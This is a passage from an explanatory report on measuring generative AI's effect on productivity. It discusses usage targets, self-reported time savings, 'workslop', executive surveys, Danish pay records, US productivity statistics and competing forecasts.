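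By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had tried the assistant. Of those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Users sent more than twice as many queries a day at the end of the month as in the first half. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% either repeated one the same person had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work. A manager who saw only the totals would have greatly overestimated how much staff relied on the assistant.

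After complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters cut it to 100 in July. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as only a guideline, so 19 branches switched at once, others switched later and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year. This let Gong and colleagues estimate the effect by difference-in-differences.

Lowering the target cut use by about 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of those 29. Work-related queries fell by fewer than three, a drop that could be due to chance, and the most job-specific queries increased. Among more than 500 sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%.

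The fall in pointless queries is convincing, because the researchers could read the queries and because use fell in each branch when that branch changed its target. The sales result is less certain, because the data came from only eight branches and the true increase could be from about 1% to 13%. Even if each query took two minutes, 100 fewer would free just over three hours a month, or about 2% of working time. For sales to rise by 7%, the rush to reach 200 must have taken up unusually valuable hours, perhaps because salespeople were also trying to close deals at the end of the month.

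The original target got many people to try the assistant, so a firm could reasonably set one for a month or two. But once staff face a fine for missing a target, the number of queries no longer measures how useful the tool is to them.

### Trends and differences between groups

Even if workers overstate their time savings, their answers can show whether savings are growing, as long as they overstate them by about the same amount each time. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of American work hours saved rose from 1.4% in late 2024 to 2.0% in late 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The increase came mostly from more people using AI. About 27% of workers used it in a given week in late 2024 and 39% in mid-2026. Dividing the share of hours saved by the share of workers using AI gives a saving per user of 5.2% of their hours in late 2024 and 5.5% in mid-2026.

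The average user reports saving barely more time than at the start of those 18 months, which is surprising given how much models improved. Recent adopters may use AI for fewer tasks, which would pull the average down. People may also use better models to do more or better work in the same hours, which the question doesn't measure. The highest answer is "more than four hours", so the question also can't detect growth among people who already saved more than that.

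Survey trends are reliable only if the questionnaire stays the same. Bick, Blandin and Deming had to revise their 2024 results after changing the order of their questions, so figures from their early posts are not comparable with the current ones.

Comparisons between groups are useful for a similar reason. In the Northeastern survey, 74% of workers in information and technology said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 54% in banking and finance, 26% in health care and 20% in hospitality. Differences that large are unlikely to come from hospitality workers giving more modest estimates. Workers with graduate degrees were also more likely than high school graduates to report saving at least an hour a week (59% compared with 20%), mostly because far more of them used AI. Among those who used it at least monthly, the gap was smaller, at about 80% compared with 67%.

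Smaller differences need more careful interpretation. Among AI users, 83% of those with formal employer training said they saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. Some of this gap may come from differences in the kind of work, as with the Danish employers who promoted chatbots, and people who have just taken a course may feel they ought to be saving time. In Korea, workers with 20 fewer years of experience reported time savings about two percentage points higher. This difference is easier to believe because novices also gained most in the customer-support trials, where researchers measured output.

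AI use reported in surveys can also differ from forecasts based on job tasks. Equitable Growth reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, while researchers would expect 61% based on the tasks in that job. This may be because medical secretaries handle private records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI about twice as much as predicted.

Estimates for a single industry or occupation are based on far fewer people than national estimates. Bick and colleagues found that AI assisted 7.0% of work hours in finance and insurance in one quarter, then 9.6%, 8.4%, 11.0% and 9.7% in the next four. A bank might have concluded that it was falling behind the industry when the figure was 11.0%, and that it had caught up three months later, even if its own use had not changed.

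## From saved time to output, pay and national statistics

Trials often find that AI cuts the time a task takes by a quarter or more, yet American workers as a whole say it saves them only about 2% of their hours. Both can be true because people still do most of their work without AI.

### Large savings on a small share of work

Bick and colleagues estimate that in the spring of 2026, American employees used generative AI during 6.3% of their work hours and would have needed another 2.2% to get the same work done without it. In every 100 hours, the work they did with AI therefore took 6.3 hours instead of 8.5, which is about 26% less time, or about 35% faster. The researchers' own figure from early 2025 was similar. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reports that they found workers 33% more productive in each hour of AI use.

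A 26% saving fits the trials, in which teachers planned lessons in 31% less time and law students with GPT-4 worked 12% to 32% faster. The figure is rough, though, because Bick and colleagues count only the time people spend using AI. Someone who gets an outline from a chatbot in ten minutes and then writes for an hour adds ten minutes to the total. In that case, AI has affected more than 8.5% of work and reduced the time it takes by less than 26%. The 6.3% is also a midpoint. If the true share were 4%, the saving on that work would be 35%, and if it were 9%, 20%.

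The total saving is small mainly because people do little of their work with AI. About 61% of workers don't use it in a given week, and the rest use it for only about 16% of their hours. Even if today's AI-assisted work took no time at all, total hours would fall by only about 8%. If everyone used AI as much as current users do, the saving would be 5.5%, even if the tools didn't improve.

Saved time is not the same as higher output. The St. Louis Fed estimated that AI users saved 5.4% of their work hours in late 2024, which it said suggested a 1.1% rise in productivity across the whole workforce. That inference holds only if people use the saved time productively and their colleagues don't lose any time.

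### New tasks and longer days

Most Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard also asked whether chatbots had created new work. About 17% of users said yes at workplaces that promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% at workplaces that didn't. The new tasks included drafting material, checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of chatbots. Checking and rule-writing are partly overhead from using AI, so hours that move into them don't add to output the way extra sales calls would.

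Workers also use AI for tasks they would previously have skipped. Anthropic reports that such tasks make up 27% of the work its engineers do with Claude, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites an OpenAI survey in which 75% of workers said they could now complete tasks they previously couldn't. Both companies sell the tools, but the claim is plausible, and it makes time savings harder to calculate. The chart that took half an hour with Copilot, and that nobody would have spent three hours making by hand, must be worth between half an hour and three hours of its maker's time. Counting two and a half hours as saved therefore overstates the gain, while the British trade department understated it by counting the half-hour as lost.

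People may also work more. In the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) describe eight months, from April to December 2025, at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal messages and interviewed more than 40 people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

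Staff worked faster, took on a wider range of work and spread it over more of the day. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then spent time correcting it and coaching the colleagues who wrote it. People sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks, and kept several AI jobs running at once. One engineer told Ranganathan and Ye that you "just work the same amount or even more."

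The study covers one company in an industry that is unusually keen on AI, and the article describes research still in progress. It had no comparison group, so the company may have become busier for other reasons, and the researchers didn't measure output. Ye told Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, that they started without a hypothesis and noticed the pattern along the way. That is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it doesn't show how common the effect is. In the much larger Copilot trial, access to the tool slightly reduced email outside working hours.

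If many employees work unrecorded extra hours when they use AI tools, some measured productivity gains are false. Suppose a salaried employee is paid for 40 hours, works 42 because she uses an AI tool through lunch, and produces 5% more. Her employer records a 5% rise in output per hour, but her output per hour worked has not changed.

### Work passed to a colleague

A person who saves time with AI may create extra work for someone else. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to fix or complete it. In their September 2025 survey of American desk workers, reported in BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that each instance took an hour and 51 minutes to deal with.

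BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers combined the reported time with workers' self-reported salaries. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, not to all employees (10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 months is about $9 million).

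Most of that money is probably not a loss to the firm. BetterUp also says that recipients spent only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work. The other hour and a half was work that somebody had to do anyway, and it shifted from the sender to the recipient. On that reading, the net loss is nearer $1.6 million, plus the time senders spent producing the slop.

The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop and whether AI had made it. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 people in one place and 1,150 in another. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that employees were producing bad memos and slides long before AI, and that the researchers have no figure for how much time those used to waste. BetterUp has since extended the survey to nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain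 and got similar answers, but it still lacks a pre-AI figure for comparison.

People's reports about their own work are harder to dismiss. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful or low quality. They mostly blamed being stretched too thin, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged AI use without detailed instructions. Robichaux is chief executive of BetterUp, which sells the kind of training the paper recommends, but few people have a motive to falsely admit to sending poor work.

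Surveys of time savings count the time such a sender saves but rarely the time the recipient loses, so the 2.2% is more likely to overstate than understate the net time saved.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models how rework can slow a whole workflow even when the average task gets faster. For example, a clerk might handle requests that arrive at random, on average one every 30 minutes, and spend exactly 20 minutes on each. By the standard queueing formula, a request waits 20 minutes on average before she starts it. If an AI tool cuts nine requests in ten to 10 minutes but errors make the rest take 90 minutes, her average falls to 18 minutes, so a trial that timed her would find a 10% saving. But the average wait rises to 37.5 minutes, because each long case delays the requests behind it.

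For this reason, *Queue & AI* warns that national estimates that multiply the share of tasks AI affects by the average saving on each can overstate the gains when rework moves work around instead of removing it. Acemoglu's forecast and Anthropic's both use this multiplication.

### Extra sales without saved time

AI can also raise a firm's output without saving employees time, which surveys about hours would miss. The online retailer in Fang and colleagues' study of product descriptions, phone notifications and Google adverts also ran randomized experiments with AI in four other parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024.

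A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%, the largest effect. AI that interpreted search queries raised sales by 2% to 3%. The researchers had less detailed data on the other two uses. Sellers won 15% more often when AI helped them contest customers' attempts to reverse payments through their banks. Customer satisfaction rose by 5.2% when AI translated live chats.

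The chatbot probably did so well because the shoppers in its comparison group had no one to ask. As with the product descriptions, AI supplied a service that had been missing. The company sold more with the same staff and prices, though nobody's working day got shorter. Shoppers were more likely to buy something but didn't spend more per order. They also didn't return more goods or leave worse ratings.

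Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with a measured rise in sales (the chatbot, search tool, product descriptions and notifications) together add about $5 per customer a year. They put this at about 6% of the growth in spending per online shopper worldwide between 2023 and 2024. Managers picked these uses because they looked promising, so the next ones may add less.

The retailer's gain is not necessarily a gain for the economy. Someone who buys a jacket there because a chatbot answered her question might otherwise have bought one elsewhere, in which case the sale only moved from one shop to another. Fang and colleagues note that if the whole industry adopts the same tools, competition could cancel the advantage. Shoppers would still get quicker answers, which national statistics hardly measure.

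### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but they averaged only an hour and a half a week.

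For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions of nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives at American firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked each executive how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and headcount, and used the answers to calculate the implied gain in revenue per worker. For example, if AI raised revenue by 0.5% and cut staff by 0.1%, the implied gain is 0.6%. The table includes the latest averages for this implied gain, from their mid-2026 column *AI, productivity, and work*.

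| Measure of AI's effect on productivity | Past | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, executives' estimates | Nine in ten report none over three years | 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, executives' direct estimates | 1.8% in 2025 | 3.0% in 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied by revenue and headcount | 0.6% in 2025 | 1.8% in 2026 |

The executives' direct estimate for 2025 is three times the one implied by their own figures for revenue and staff. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises because better products and faster work take time to bring in revenue. That may explain part of it, but people also overestimate the time AI saves them, and executives who approved the spending have a reason to think it worked. The gap would also appear if firms passed their savings on to customers as lower prices.

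The forecasts are even further apart, with executives in the four-country survey expecting about 0.5% a year and the American finance chiefs expecting 3.0% in a single year. The samples differ, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. People asked by what percentage AI has raised productivity may feel that zero is the wrong answer. If they are asked instead whether it has had an impact, they may say no when the effect is 1%, because few managers could detect a change that small in their own firm.

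Across the surveys, most firms have done little with AI so far. The median firm in the finance chiefs' survey had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 an employee. More than 40% of firms had invested nothing in 2025, most often because they thought the technology was immature. Where productivity rose, executives linked the gains more closely to new products and better service than to cost cuts, which fits the retail experiments.

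### Pay and jobs in Denmark

If AI makes people more productive, some of the gain might reach their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard have the best data on this because Denmark's statistical office let them link survey answers to official monthly records of each respondent's earnings, hours and occupation. They surveyed 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people, and 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024.

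They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users up to December 2024. They found no average effect above 2% on pay or hours, and this held among people who used chatbots daily and among those who reported large benefits. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, including those where pay is negotiated individually. Workplaces that promoted chatbots didn't hire, dismiss or pay staff differently from other workplaces.

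In Denmark, as in the United States, the number of early-career workers has fallen in occupations where AI is useful. But it fell just as much at workplaces that hadn't adopted chatbots, so something other than chatbot adoption probably explains most of the Danish decline up to 2024.

Workers could have become more productive without a detectable rise in pay. Danish users reported saving about 3% of their time. If employers had passed on half of that, pay would have risen by 1.5%, too little for the study to detect. Many people had also started using chatbots on their own, and employers won't raise pay for a gain they don't know about. Most workers in these occupations negotiate pay once a year, so there had been time for only one or two rounds.

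Chatbot users were, however, more likely to have changed occupation, by the equivalent of about four full-time jobs for every hundred users. They moved most often into IT support and clerical work, which don't require formal qualifications. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed people. If that applies to four people in a hundred, it raises average pay by only about 0.5%, so large gains for a few people may not show up in the average. But the difference-in-differences method can't rule out that ambitious people are more likely both to try a new tool and to look for a better job.

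The Danish records end before office agents were in common use and mostly reflect chatbot use in 2023 and 2024. A similar study with records up to the end of 2026 could reach a different conclusion.

American pay figures are more recent but don't separate workers who used AI from those who didn't. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that in the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay after inflation fell at an annual rate of 3.1% while output per hour rose at 1.4%. Workers' share of output was 52.9%, the lowest since 1947. These figures are consistent with employers keeping the gains from AI, but also with a burst of inflation.

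### The latest national figures

US output per hour in private business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This is how much it would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so the actual rise over the three months was about 0.9%. The table compares the rate with earlier figures.

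| Period | Growth in US output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |
| Whole year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The quarterly numbers fluctuate far too much to reveal an effect of AI, and they are revised after publication. BLS raised the 5.2% figure from 4.9% after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. The same revision, which covered most of 2024 and 2025, helped raise average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. Brynjolfsson relied partly on the weaker job figures when he wrote that the AI take-off was visible, but they changed the longer-run average fairly little.

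The longer periods are more informative, but their timing makes it hard to credit AI for the faster growth. *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* (Batten) dates that growth to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and hardly any firm had reorganised around it. Output per hour grew 2.7% a year from then to the third quarter of 2025, or about 7.6% in total. By late 2025, workers said AI was saving them 2.0% of their hours. Even if they had turned all of that time into output, AI would account for only about a quarter of the rise.

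Productivity growth slowed to 2.1% in the most recent year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), although AI use was higher than ever. Bick and colleagues found that the share of hours saved rose from 1.8% to 2.2% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. That increase would add at most about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

This ceiling counts only saved time, not gains like the retailer's extra sales or the output of AI companies. Those gains would have to be large to change the conclusion that most of the recent growth has other causes.

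### Delayed gains or small ones

Optimists can point to computers as a precedent for gains that arrive late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained such delays with the "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a powerful general technology has to train people, redesign jobs and clean up its data. The hours spent on this are investments, but statisticians mostly count them as ordinary labour that produced nothing, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

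Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For one year, five of them stop their normal work to reorganise the firm around AI. Output falls to 95 units, and measured productivity drops by 5%. The next year all 100 return to normal work and produce 108 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 14%, though it is only 8% higher than before the reorganisation. The statistics understate progress in the first year and overstate it in the second.

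Humlum and Vestergaard think the Danish labour market looks like the bottom of such a curve, with widespread adoption, a lot of training and no effect yet on pay or hours. A small amount of hidden effort could produce this result. An hour a week spent learning the tools or rearranging work is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, enough to cancel the entire time saving that American workers report.

The J-curve argument has two problems. First, low productivity growth today fits the J-curve, but it fits a technology that will never do much equally well, so the theory can't be tested until someone says how long the delay should last. Second, firms don't seem to be investing much. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones. Extra equipment per worker accounted for only about 15% of the productivity gains attributed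 to AI, whereas it was central to the computer boom of the 1990s. A firm that has bought everyone a chatbot and changed nothing else has not made a large hidden investment that could pay off, though it may still make one later.

Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Labour savings raise total factor productivity in proportion to labour's share of output, which is about 53%. Surveyed workers say they save 2.2% of their hours, so the gain so far would be about 1.15%. That is nearly twice Acemoglu's maximum for the decade, only about two years after he made the forecast.

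That calculation assumes that workers report their savings accurately and that all the saved time becomes output. The British trade department's diary corrections cut Copilot users' reported savings by more than half. The same cut here would leave about 0.5%, which is still three-quarters of Acemoglu's total for the decade. The share of hours saved is also rising. Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low unless most of the saved time is wasted, goes into rework or only offsets the cost of the tools. Those are real possibilities, since the Taobao support staff saved time but handled no more chats.

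By the same arithmetic, the data do not yet support the most optimistic forecasts. Anthropic expects AI to add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, but reported time savings are rising by less than half a point a year. Baslandze and colleagues give Aghion and Bunel's range for total factor productivity as 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, and today's data are compatible with most of the lower half of that range. Executives in the four-country survey expect a gain of about 0.5% a year. In the Indeed Hiring Lab's survey of economists, 70% expected a modest-to-moderate boost and 4% a transformative one.

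### Data that would separate them

National totals are a poor way to choose between these views, because ordinary swings in growth are larger than most of the forecast gains. Comparing firms would be better. Humlum and Vestergaard know which Danish workplaces adopted chatbots, trained their staff and encouraged use, but their revenue data ended in 2022, so they would need later records to test whether adopters produced more. If the J-curve is right, the firms that trained and reorganised most should lag behind similar firms at first and overtake them within a few years. If Acemoglu is right, the two groups should stay close throughout.

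Industry data allow a rougher version of the same test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* now covers 2025, and surveys show that people in information and finance use AI far more than people in hospitality. If a productivity gap opened between those industries after 2023 and grew as AI use grew, it would be evidence against Acemoglu's prediction. The absence of a gap would be weaker evidence for it, because even if his predicted gain fell entirely on industries that make up a quarter of the economy, it would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to their productivity growth, which is too little to detect in annual industry data.

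Neither comparison would show what happens between the saved hour and the finished product. To find out, firms would have to record how long AI-assisted work takes, including the time its recipients spend on it, and how many hours staff spend on training and reorganisation. If training and reorganisation take many hours at first and fewer later, while output rises, the gains were delayed. If firms have put almost no time into reorganising and output is still flat, there is no hidden investment to produce a J-curve, and gains would have to come from better tools or from firms starting to reorganise.
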